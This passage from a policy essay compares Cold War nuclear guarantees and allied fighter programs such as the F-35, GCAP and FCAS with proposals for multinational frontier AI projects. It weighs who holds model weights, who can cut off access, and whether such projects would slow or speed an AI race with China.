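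The spending column is probably more relevant to AI, because AI is more like ordinary military equipment than like nuclear weapons. A state can have a working army without nuclear weapons, but armed forces use AI for targeting, planning, drones and supplies. American allies such as West Germany and South Korea kept large armies throughout the Cold War. If guarantees affect military AI about as much as Narang's treaty features affect military budgets, allies would spend somewhat less on their own defense programs but not close them.

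### Protection with a threat attached

West Germany's case suggests that protection may not be enough. The country had an American treaty guarantee, hundreds of thousands of American troops, and American nuclear weapons on its soil, but its leaders were still interested in having their own. In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, Gerzhoy (2015) studied West Germany's pursuit of the bomb from 1954 to 1969 and concluded that, to end that pursuit, the United States may also have needed to threaten to abandon West Germany.

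Gerzhoy argues that an ally can never be sure its protector will still defend it in ten years, however many troops are there now, so it wants both the guarantee and its own bomb. The protector therefore has to make it choose, by threatening to withdraw if the ally builds a bomb and promising to stay if it does not. This works best on an ally that depends heavily on the protector's forces.

Miller finds the history convincing but asks how much reassurance is enough. West Germany became interested in nuclear weapons again after President Johnson dropped a plan for a shared NATO nuclear force, even though American troops had stayed. Lanoszka's more basic objection is that if fear of abandonment makes an ally want the bomb, threatening to abandon it could make it want the bomb more. He thinks economic and technological pressure works better.

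South Korea's history gives both of them some support. The United States withdrew about 20,000 troops in 1971, and South Korea began secret weapons work soon after. Between 1974 and 1976 American officials pressed it to ratify the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and give up a plant for separating plutonium, warning that the whole relationship was at risk. The pressure seemed to work until President Carter took office in 1977 with a plan to withdraw all American ground troops.

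That year a South Korean nuclear scientist told the American ambassador that the problem could be solved if the United States gave his country the same "nuclear umbrella policy" as Japan. South Korea was already under the American nuclear umbrella, and American nuclear weapons were stationed there. The suggestion exasperated the ambassador, and it shows that a guarantee can achieve little if people in the protected country don't believe in it or don't know about it. Carter eventually abandoned the withdrawal. South Korea never built a bomb, though Lanoszka notes that it continued to violate its inspection agreement into the early 1980s.

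Taiwan also gave in to American pressure to stop its nuclear weapons work in the 1970s, when it relied on the United States for protection and reactor fuel. The American defense treaty with Taiwan ended in 1980. Taiwanese scientists later resumed secret weapons work, and in 1988 the United States made Taiwan shut down a research reactor after a senior nuclear official defected.

Lanoszka concludes from such cases that preventing an ally's interest in nuclear weapons is easier than eliminating it later. Korda (2018) warns against relying on promises or threats alone, because the ally is then likely to hedge. Japan and Germany, for example, have no nuclear weapons but have had plants that could produce bomb material.

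### France's bomb inside the alliance

France built its own nuclear weapons even though the United States was committed to defending it. The usual explanation is that the American promise lost credibility once the Soviet Union could destroy American cities. In 1959 President de Gaulle asked Eisenhower whether future American presidents would risk those cities for Berlin, Brussels and Paris.

Sagan finds this explanation weak. French leaders started secret weapons research in December 1954 and funded a prototype in May 1955. Both decisions came before the Suez crisis of 1956, which many historians treat as decisive because American and Soviet pressure forced France to withdraw from Egypt. Seven other European countries, including West Germany, Italy and Sweden, faced a similar Soviet threat and could have built a bomb but did not. Sagan thinks France was different because it had been a great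 power, was losing its empire, and saw the bomb as a way to remain important. When a strategist sent de Gaulle a book on nuclear doctrine, he replied that the only important question was whether France would remain France.

Gerzhoy's research weakens this comparison. West Germany wanted nuclear weapons and gave them up under pressure, so it is not an example of a country that felt safe without them. Sweden also planned for a bomb before deciding against it. Prestige still helps explain why France continued its program, but France may have differed from its neighbours partly because nobody stopped it.

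De Gaulle told Eisenhower that NATO denied France a share in decisions and that only France's own atomic weapons could make its defense independent. A stronger guarantee would not satisfy a government that thinks like this, because it objects to depending on the protector. The French defense ministry's choice of a domestic AI supplier suggests that some of this attitude survives.

### Doubts about American protection

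Allies have new reasons to doubt the American promise. The current American national security and defense strategies do not explicitly mention extended nuclear deterrence, the use of America's nuclear weapons to protect its allies, according to The Cipher Brief's *The Nuclear Umbrella Is Bent Not Broken*. The second Trump administration has also not published a nuclear policy review, though every administration since 1994 had done so.

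In January 2026 there were new calls in Germany for the country to have its own tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller weapons meant for use on or near a battlefield. Days later, German media reported that most of the public was opposed. Payne (2026) doubts that Germany will leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty to build a bomb under present conditions but describes the situation as very changeable. By August, Rühle (2026), in *U.S. Extended Nuclear Deterrence*, still considered new national programs in Europe unlikely and thought the most plausible alternative was talks with France about its nuclear weapons. Europeans who doubt their protector therefore seem to look first for another one, rather than build their own weapons.

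The debate in South Korea is older and more open. *Friendly Proliferation* (Chevreuil, 2026) dates a change in the debate to 2023, when President Yoon Suk-yeol spoke publicly about the country's ability to build nuclear weapons. North Korea's arsenal is the main reason for the debate, and worry about American protection is another. The Washington Declaration of April 2023, which gave South Korea a larger role in American nuclear planning, calmed the debate without ending it.

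Some American writers now argue that the United States should accept nuclear-armed allies. Dalton (2026) replies that they rarely consider what would happen next. War on the Rocks warns that the United States might explicitly withdraw its protection or assurances from Ukraine, Poland, South Korea and Taiwan if they sought the bomb.

Doubts about security guarantees seem to have changed what politicians say about nuclear weapons more than what governments build, but this may be a poor guide to how governments would act on AI. Building a bomb takes years, breaks a treaty that nearly every country has signed, and invites sanctions. An ally that doubts its guarantee could start expanding its military AI program next month without breaking any comparable treaty.

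### What a guarantee could cover for AI

#### Defense against attack

An ally could promise to help if someone attacks with AI. If the attack is an invasion by AI-guided drones and tanks, existing alliances already cover it. Cyberattacks are harder, because the victim has to know who the attacker was. The attacker is deterred if:

a × r × C > G

Here G is what the attacker gains, C is what it loses if the ally retaliates, a is the chance that the victim can convincingly identify it, and r is the chance that the ally then retaliates. Suppose an invader would gain 10 and lose 1,000 to nuclear retaliation, and is certain to be identified, so a is 1. Deterrence then only requires r to exceed 1%, which is why Healey could worry little about deterring the Russians. Suppose instead that a cyberattacker would gain 10 and lose 20 to a proportionate response, and the victim can identify it 60% of the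 time. In that case r has to exceed 83% to deter the attack.

Attribution can be slow, too. In February 2018 hackers disrupted computers at the Winter Olympics in South Korea and planted clues that pointed to North Korea. Security researchers showed within weeks that the clues were false, but the United States did not charge Russian military intelligence officers until October 2020. AI could help investigators trace attacks faster, but also help attackers forge better clues.

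A security guarantee can protect countries without relying on retaliation. Repairing software flaws in power stations and hospitals helps protect them from any attacker, and a civilian joint project could supply this part of the guarantee itself.

Allies can also fear a strong protector. In *How Credible Nuclear Security Guarantees Backfire*, Sukin surveyed 1,233 people in Britain in 2021 about an imagined Russian attack on a NATO country, varying how credible the American guarantee was. A credible guarantee increased support for investing in Britain's own nuclear forces, apparently because people feared that the United States would escalate the war. The survey measured public opinion, not government policy, in a country that already had nuclear weapons, but AI could easily raise the same fear. If American systems could respond to a cyberattack within minutes, an ally bordering the attacker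 might want its own AI partly to have a say in what happened.

#### Access to an ally's models

A second kind of guarantee would promise an ally's armed forces continued access to the protector's best models. A major advantage is that the ally could check every day whether the models still worked, whereas nobody knows whether a nuclear guarantee will hold until a war starts.

However, the protector could cut off access in a crisis, particularly if it disagreed with the ally's actions. The Pentagon would not accept even a limited veto from an American company, so other armed forces would have reason to worry about a foreign government's veto over every use. The protector could instead give the ally the model weights, but would then lose much of its leverage.

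An ally that accepted hosted access would therefore probably keep some chips and engineers of its own, much as Japan and Germany kept nuclear plants.

#### A promise to respect sovereignty

MacAskill's draft treaty includes a promise to respect the sovereignty of outside countries that refrain from frontier training and from attacking members. This promise is weaker than a commitment to defend those countries, because it requires only restraint.

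Ukraine accepted a similar promise in 1994, when it agreed to give up the more than 4,000 nuclear weapons left on its territory after the Soviet collapse. Moscow still controlled the launch codes for the long-range missiles. The United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect Ukraine's independence and borders, but Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. According to *Assurances Are Not Guarantees*, about 30% of Ukrainians wanted to keep nuclear weapons in 1994, and by December 2024, 73% wanted them back. Ukraine has signed 28 security agreements with individual partners, which officials describe as supplements to NATO membership, not substitutes for it.

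The promise was weak because one of the states making it was also the most likely to break it. MacAskill's draft has the same problem, because the project's members would have the strongest AI and so the greatest ability to violate any country's sovereignty. Someone would also have to judge whether a country was still in good standing and entitled to the promise, and the United States would have a majority of the project's votes.

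His plan has one safeguard that Ukraine lacked. Developers would train the project's AI not to be loyal to any single country, so it might refuse to help with an invasion even if a member's government ordered it. This could make the promise more credible than a signature alone, at least for models the project still controls. But armed forces dislike such refusals (the Pentagon has requested "minimal refusal rates"), and a member could use a different model. The treaty would also need to define a violation. An AI-guided invasion would clearly count, but governments disagree about espionage and online propaganda.

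This bargain would be easier for most states to accept than for China. Most states could not afford a training run above the draft's limit anyway, so they would give up almost nothing in exchange for a security guarantee, while China would give up a great deal.

#### Who would make the threats?

The nuclear guarantees that worked best came with pressure not to build the bomb, because the United States did not want its allies to have it. But it mostly wants them to have stronger conventional forces. In June 2025 NATO members agreed, under American pressure, to raise defense and related spending to 5% of GDP by 2035. An American president who asks for that is unlikely to threaten to abandon Germany for building military AI. The threat would make more sense if it applied only to frontier training outside an exclusive project, which is rarer than military AI work in general and easier to detect.

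### The United States and China

No third state could guarantee the security of either the United States or China against the other. *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (Monteiro and Debs 2014) finds that only very powerful states and weak states without firm guarantees decide that nuclear weapons are essential to their security. Firmer guarantees can help the weak states, but the United States and China are very powerful, and each would have only its own weapons to punish the other for breaking a promise.

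American guarantees to other countries may add to the rivalry. *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) cites critics who say that protecting allies has made the United States more interested in missile defense and in weapons that can destroy an enemy's nuclear forces. Similarly, the United States would want very good military AI to defend Japan against a Chinese military equipped with AI. Total spending might fall, because one large program can protect several allies, but the American program, which worries Beijing most, would grow.

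China may still prefer that its neighbors rely on American protection rather than build their own military AI programs. Petrovics (2026), in *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, warns that Russia and China could face nuclear competition on several fronts if nearby American allies chose their own arsenals over American protection. The same could happen with AI, and Japan might alarm Beijing less if it relied on Washington than if it had its own frontier military AI program.

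The remaining substitutes are deterrence, arms control and mutual restraint. Nuclear deterrence already makes both countries hard to conquer, as Fearon argues, but they still want an advantage in a war over Taiwan. The record of arms control is mixed. Robichaud notes that governments were much better at stopping the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries than at limiting the superpowers' arsenals, which still held about 57,000 weapons when the Cold War ended. Petrovics gives arms control agreements more credit for slowing the race, and points out that the superpowers signed many of them during periods of intense distrust. Most of these agreements covered only one type of weapon or delivery system and had strong verification. But China still refuses to join arms control talks.

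A narrow limit on military AI may still be possible. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government wanted to hand that decision to a machine, so neither gave up much. The agreement included no way to verify compliance and did not restrict any other military use of AI.

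## Allied defense programs as models for an AI project run by a bloc

States could also drop the peaceful-use clause and pool frontier AI only among allies. Such a project could include military work, so its members' armed forces would have less reason to look elsewhere for AI models. Allies have often developed weapons together, and many of their disputes have been over who sees how the weapon works, who may change it, and who can take it away.

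### Britain and the American bomb

In 1941 a British government committee concluded that a uranium bomb was practical. Britain could not afford to build one during the war, so in August 1943 Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt agreed to combine their efforts in the United States. Each promised not to use the bomb against a third country without the other's consent. Dozens of British scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American program that made the first bombs. In September 1944 the two leaders privately agreed to continue full collaboration after the war.

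Britain formally consented in July 1945 to the use of the bomb against Japan, so Belfield's claim that the allies had no part in decisions and no access to the bomb is slightly too strong. But the collaboration ended soon after the war. In August 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which barred officials from sharing nuclear weapons information with any foreign country. Most members of Congress did not know about the wartime agreements when they voted. By then Roosevelt was dead, and American officials had misplaced their copy of the 1944 note. In 1948 Britain gave up its right to consent to the use of American bombs in return for a limited exchange of information.

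Britain tested its own bomb in October 1952. Ernest Bevin, as foreign secretary, had reportedly told colleagues that Britain needed one with a Union Jack on it, whatever it cost. The American law removed the main alternative to a national program, but it did not create the demand for a British bomb. In December 1945, eight months before Congress acted, British ministers had already approved a reactor to make plutonium.

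Talks on renewing the partnership collapsed in 1950, when Klaus Fuchs, a Manhattan Project physicist with British citizenship, confessed to spying for the Soviet Union. Congress reopened the exchange in 1958, after the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik and Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb. The amended law let the United States share weapon designs only with an ally that had already made "substantial progress" on atomic weapons, a condition that Britain met and France did not. The law therefore rewarded allies for having a separate weapons program, and a junior partner in an AI project could reasonably conclude that it should keep a separate AI program.

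Britain has since bought American missiles for its submarines and fitted them with British-made warheads. It can fire the missiles without American permission, but it depends on an American base to service them. If Washington withdrew its support, Britain would keep a working deterrent for a while, then gradually lose it. An ally with a copy of a project's model weights would be in much the same position, except that its model would probably become outdated far sooner than a missile.

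### The F-35

Belfield considers the F-35 a more relevant model for an AI project than CERN. The F-35 is an American stealth fighter that Lockheed Martin builds with suppliers in allied countries. Eight countries helped pay for its development, in three tiers. Britain contributed about $2 billion, Italy $1 billion and the Netherlands $800 million, while Turkey, Canada, Australia, Norway and Denmark each paid between $110 million and $175 million. The tiers reflected how much technology a partner received, how freely its companies could bid for work, and how early it could get planes.

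In 2012 the Pentagon estimated that developing the F-35 would cost about $55 billion. Belfield gives the initial research and development cost as $400 billion, which is roughly what the Pentagon expected to pay to develop and buy its whole F-35 fleet. Belfield compares the $400 billion with the cost of a data center that could train a model with 10²⁹ FLOP, about five thousand times the compute used for GPT-4. The partners covered less than a tenth of the F-35's development cost, which helps explain why the United States could largely set the terms. An AI project that cost hundreds of billions might need much more of the allies' money, which would give them a better claim to control.

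The F-35 also shows how long joint weapons programs can take. The US Marines declared their first F-35s ready for combat in 2015, about five years later than planned. From July 2023, the Pentagon refused to accept new planes for about a year because an upgrade to their computers and software was unfinished.

Britain was the only partner in the top tier, but it still had to press for access to the software. In 2006 it threatened to leave unless it received the technology to operate and upgrade its planes independently, and President Bush and Prime Minister Blair agreed to this. Three years later, the Pentagon official in charge of the foreign partners said none of them would get the source code. Partners can instead load their own data about local threats, such as enemy radars, which they prepare in laboratories in the United States. Israel, which did not belong to any of the three tiers,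 negotiated the right to install some of its own electronics, giving it more freedom than some of the countries that had paid to develop the plane.

The United States also showed that it can remove a partner when it expelled Turkey from the F-35 program in 2019 for buying Russian air defense missiles. Turkish companies were making about 900 of the plane's parts, and Turkey had planned to buy 100 planes but never received any. European governments became more worried about their own dependence in March 2025, when Washington briefly stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine. Some politicians asked whether the F-35 had a "kill switch", and the Pentagon said it did not. But the planes need American spare parts and software updates, so withholding these would eventually ground many of them.

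### A fighter that its owners can modify

Britain, Italy and Japan are developing a fighter together under the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), partly to have more control than F-35 buyers get. Tony Osborne, a journalist at Aviation Week, told a committee of the UK Parliament that the program's principles include more "freedom of modification" and greater freedom of action than earlier generations of aircraft had. In a response published by Parliament, the British government agreed that the program was key to keeping sovereignty in combat air. It also wanted to preserve the necessary skills, and more than 3,500 people were already working on the plane in Britain. Such skills matter for AI too, because permission to modify a model is of little use to a country without engineers who can do it.

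Nobody can test the promise yet, because the plane is not due until 2035. The partners own equal shares of Edgewing, the company developing it, and each can delay the others. Britain did so in 2026 by failing to agree on its defense budget. *UK defense plan to unlock fresh GCAP contract before Farnborough Airshow* (Kington, 2026) reports that the partners had to sign a stopgap contract worth £686 million to keep work going for three months. The Japanese prime minister reportedly threatened to cancel a visit to Britain and go to France instead. Britain committed £8.6 billion over four years on 30 June, the day the stopgap ran out.

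Three days later the partners gave Edgewing £4.6 billion for 18 months of work, according to *Multibillion-dollar contract secures 'major step forward' for GCAP fighter jet* (Kington, 2026). That is about £256 million a month, compared with £229 million under the stopgap, so the dispute probably damaged trust more than it slowed the work. If a similar dispute caused an AI project to miss a single order of chips, its members could fall a generation behind.

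### The fighter that France and Germany abandoned

France and Germany launched their own joint fighter project in 2017, and Spain joined later. The fighter was the core of the Future Combat Air System, which would also include drones and a secure network to connect everything. In June 2026 the French and German leaders gave up on the fighter. *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project* (Rinke, 2026) puts the cost of the whole project at €100 billion and attributes the decision to disputes over control and specifications. *Schweden oder Briten* (Linnemann, 2026) describes years of argument between France's Dassault and Airbus, which represented Germany and Spain, over leadership and shares of the work.

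The countries also wanted different planes. France needed a fighter that could carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier, and Chancellor Friedrich Merz said Germany did not. France had left an earlier European fighter program in 1985 after similar disagreements and built the Rafale by itself. Both times, the partners split even though they were not afraid of each other and faced a common threat from Moscow.

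The network linking aircraft and drones is the part of FCAS most like an AI project, and it did better than the fighter jet. A German official told AFP, in *Merz, Macron agree to halt FCAS fighter jet plan*, that the network would continue as a European system. Rinke's account suggests that keeping the network was partly a way for President Macron to avoid declaring the whole project dead. Still, partners can share a network more easily than an airframe, because each can connect its own equipment to it. A general-purpose model has the same advantage, since the French navy and the German air force could each adapt the same model.

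Germany has been looking for another fighter since June:

- **Build one at home.** Airbus and seven other companies formed a mostly German consortium within days, as Space War's *German consortium hopes to build new fighter jet after FCAS collapse* reported. Boris Pistorius, the defense minister, has ruled out a purely German plane because he thinks the country's industry could not manage it alone.
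- **Start again with Sweden and Spain.** A leaked ministry paper preferred this because the three air forces have similar needs. Linnemann warns that someone may have leaked it to strengthen Germany's hand in other talks.
- **Join GCAP.** Britain's new prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed this in October. In November the Financial Times reported that Italy's defense minister wanted Germany to be only an observer, which would give it no role in the design. Rome denied this and said observer status would be a first step to full membership, according to Linnemann (2026), in *Kampfjet-Nachfolge*.

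Italy and Japan reportedly fear that another partner would slow the program and take work from their companies. Edgewing's chief executive, Marco Zoff, insists that it could take in more companies without undue delay, according to Aviation Week's *GCAP Program Faces 'Trade-Offs' If More Partner Nations Enter*. hartpunkt's *Kampfflugzeugentwicklung* (2026) reported on 26 November that Berlin was still exploring the British and Swedish options. Pistorius wants to choose by the end of March 2027, almost ten months after the old project collapsed. A plane developed with Sweden would arrive in the early 2040s. Air forces can keep their existing fighters flying longer while governments negotiate, but a ten-month delay would matter more in frontier AI, where ten months is a long time.

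### Sharing military AI under AUKUS

Australia, Britain and the United States already share some military AI under AUKUS, the security partnership they formed in 2021. The larger part of AUKUS will supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. The other part, often called Pillar II, covers advanced technology, including AI, cyber tools and underwater drones.

In April 2023 the three countries tested AI together at Upavon in southern England. Their drones and ground vehicles worked as a group to find and track military targets. The teams retrained models while the drones were flying and exchanged models between countries. Later that year, they tested robotic vehicles in Australia against jamming and other electronic attacks. The Upavon test is probably the closest existing example of allies sharing military models that each can modify. The models were small and narrow, though, so sharing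 them required far less trust than sharing a frontier model would.

American export rules have been a serious obstacle. They can apply to any product containing controlled American technology, so an Australian company might need Washington's permission to send its own improved version to Britain. In 2024 the United States exempted much of its defense trade with Britain and Australia from licensing, but it kept a list of exceptions. The defense trade treaties it signed with both countries in 2007 also provided exemptions, but not for technology that lets several unmanned systems recognize targets automatically, which is what the Upavon teams were working on. If an AI project depended on exemptions like these, its members would have to settle them before the first model was ready.

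Pillar II has no common budget comparable to GCAP's, and critics have complained that it covers many areas of work but has few finished products. The Pentagon completed a review of AUKUS in December 2025 and kept the partnership.

### Belfield's American-led partnership

Belfield wants the United States, its allies and the leading Western AI companies to train frontier models together. He rejects a joint project with China partly because he thinks including an adversary would create an unacceptable risk of espionage. He names Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and some European NATO countries among the likely members. The members would start with a pilot project and decide at each stage whether to pay for a bigger one.

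Chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the project first, and perhaps eventually only to the project. Once it had trained its models, the project could pass the older chips on to companies in member countries. The project would then do nearly all frontier training, even though the partnership would not legally ban others from doing it.

Belfield's proposal has no peaceful-use clause. He wants the project to be "peaceful", but he means that it should not create instability or provoke a war, so a member's armed forces could still use its models. He expects the United States to get first access to advanced capabilities and the greatest defense benefit, as it does with the F-35.

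The computers would be on American soil, and American security agencies would protect them. Belfield suggests two ways to give members access to the models. The project could keep the weights and answer members' requests. Or it could send the weights to licensed companies or public agencies in each country, which could adapt the models and offer them to local users. On a plain reading, a defense ministry could be one of those agencies. An international inspectorate would watch for unauthorized copies and for training that gives the models dangerous abilities.

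Under Belfield's proposal, the United States would make the final decisions after notifying or consulting its allies. He thinks the allies would still have some influence because they could withdraw, and because the project would need Dutch chipmaking machines, Taiwanese chips and cheap Canadian or Scandinavian electricity. But he admits that East Asian allies depend on the United States for defense against China, so their threat to leave would not be very credible. Belfield would ask allied ministries to accept this dependence, although the Pentagon refused far weaker limits from an American supplier.

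Belfield ranks his proposal first on five of seven desirable qualities, ahead of a purely American project and a company-run one. He ranks it second on security, behind the American project, and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgments, but the fighter programs support the low ranking on feasibility.

### A partnership of middle powers

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes a project without the United States, meant to avoid dependence on it. The members would be "AI bridge powers", countries that have good researchers and some computing power but cannot stay at the frontier alone. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio contributed to the paper.

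They argue that such countries now have to choose between relying on American or Chinese models, whose suppliers can copy their data or cut off their access, and avoiding those models, which leaves them behind economically and militarily. Open models do not solve this, partly because their licenses may forbid military use and because governments may stop companies from releasing the most capable ones. They write that defense planning should not rely on systems that a country can lose the legal right to use.

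The blueprint is openly military in part. It lists national security among its main aims, says the partnership would strengthen members' armed forces even if it never led the world, and has no peaceful-use clause. It does not specify who should hold the model weights. The founders could license the models, run them through a central body, release them openly, or combine these methods. The blueprint assumes licensing for illustration and suggests that a country's rights could depend on how much money, computing power, data or talent it contributed.

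Six governments that each paid as much as Britain is paying for GCAP would raise about $68 billion over four years. That would cover the blueprint's projected costs for a leading training run in 2028, which are $6.6 billion for the run and $20.6 billion for the computers, though the blueprint describes its figures as unreliable. It might not cover a whole development program, because a developer also needs to run many experiments, and the blueprint puts OpenAI's Stargate project at more than $100 billion a year.

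Computing power is a harder problem. According to the blueprint's chart for October 2025, the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. China had 231,000, and the other six members of the G7 had 79,000 between them. The European Union's five planned "gigafactories" would add at least 100,000 chips each by 2027, if they open on time. Most of the chips would come from American companies, so Washington could still slow the project by blocking the sales. The members would depend on the United States less than F-35 buyers do, though perhaps more than they expect.

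### What the members would have to settle

The existing fighter programs and the AI proposals answer the main questions differently:

| | F-35 | GCAP | Belfield's partnership | Middle-power blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the design or weights? | The United States and Lockheed Martin | The three partners | The project in the United States, perhaps also licensed bodies elsewhere | The founders decide |
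| Who may modify it? | Mainly the United States | Each partner, if they keep the promise | Licensed bodies, under monitoring | The founders decide; it expects companies to adapt the models |
| Who can cut off access? | The United States | No single partner, though each can delay funding | The United States | Depends on the license; American chip suppliers could limit future models |
| How do partners share the work? | Companies compete for contracts | Equal ownership of the main company | A lead contractor with allied subcontractors | A few main sites, with rights perhaps linked to contributions |

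Giving every member the weights would best satisfy their armed forces, but it would also give spies more places to steal them from. Suppose each copy has a 2% chance of being stolen in a year. With nine independent sites, the chance of at least one theft is about 17%. The real numbers are unknown, and well-guarded sites might share the same weaknesses, but the United States would almost certainly cite Fuchs as a reason to keep the weights at home.

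Members could compromise by storing copies of an older model in each country and running the newest one centrally. An ally that lost access to the newest model could then still use the older one to defend itself. It would also need trained staff, secure computers and the software for adapting the model, because with the weights alone it would be in roughly the position of an F-35 owner without the source code.

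Work on an AI project may be easier to divide than work on a fighter jet, since most of the money would probably go to chips, which only a few companies in the world can make. The members would still compete to host the data centers and employ the best researchers. Giving each country its share of every task might satisfy their parliaments but produce a second-rate model. Open competition for contracts, as in the F-35 program, reduces this risk, but an ally whose companies kept losing would struggle to defend its contribution at home.

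### Would a bloc project slow the race or speed it up?

A bloc project could end some duplication. Suppose three allies each spend 30 units on separate frontier programs that do much of the same work. Together they could spend 45 units on one program, which would be larger than any of the three, and save the other 45. They could also spend all 90 and try to get as far ahead as possible. A rival that spends 60 would probably prepare for the 90-unit program, because it could not be sure that the allies would stop at 45.

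Beijing would probably have little reason to worry about the allies' computers alone, since adding the rest of the G7 to the United States would increase its computing power by only about 7%, based on chip counts. The allies would also bring talent, electricity and control over chipmaking, however. Belfield's plan to combine the American companies' efforts in one place would be more alarming to Beijing, because it would give a single government-led project with military users most of the world's AI computing power. In MacAskill's version, the United States would also have a majority of the votes.

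The middle-power project would frighten China less, because it would start with much less computing power than China has. But it would add a third competitor to the race, and its backers urge governments to act quickly before "a critical window of opportunity" closes. They hope it would encourage safer practices elsewhere by attracting researchers who care about safety. That may happen, but the managers of a project that is behind and short of money will also be tempted to rush testing.

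Belfield, like MacAskill, responds to the danger of racing by arguing that a secure lead allows more caution. The early nuclear age only weakly supports this. The United States built bombs slowly in the first two years of its monopoly, but it sped up before the monopoly ended and kept expanding its arsenal through the 1950s while it was far ahead. Its lead made restraint possible but didn't ensure that leaders would choose it. Hegseth's strategy treats American advantages in AI as a reason to go faster.

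The project would also need a long lead. Chinese developers have released models only months behind the best American ones, which leaves little time for extra safety work. Belfield would widen the gap by keeping advanced chips from China, and he accepts that China might see this as a threat to its security and political system. Chip restrictions meant to give the project enough of a lead to slow down could therefore prompt China to develop AI faster.

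Belfield thinks the allies would provide some reassurance, because an American president could order a secret AI attack alone but would find it harder to persuade several governments to join one without anyone noticing. This is plausible for a large group, though Britain, France and Israel kept their plan to attack Egypt in 1956 secret, even from Washington. The reassurance also depends on whether the allies could stop an attack or would only hear about it. Under Belfield's rules, the United States would usually consult them but would make the decision itself.

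The project could reassure China more directly by giving it evidence. Members would already need to tell each other when a training run would start, how much computing power it would use and how the model had performed in tests. Belfield suggests sharing some of this with adversaries, and perhaps eventually letting them inspect the project. That could reduce the fear of a hidden breakthrough without giving away the model's weights. An agreement to stop at current levels would be much harder to reach, because China would have to accept second place. The Soviet Union refused to do that when Eisenhower offered to freeze the production of bomb material.
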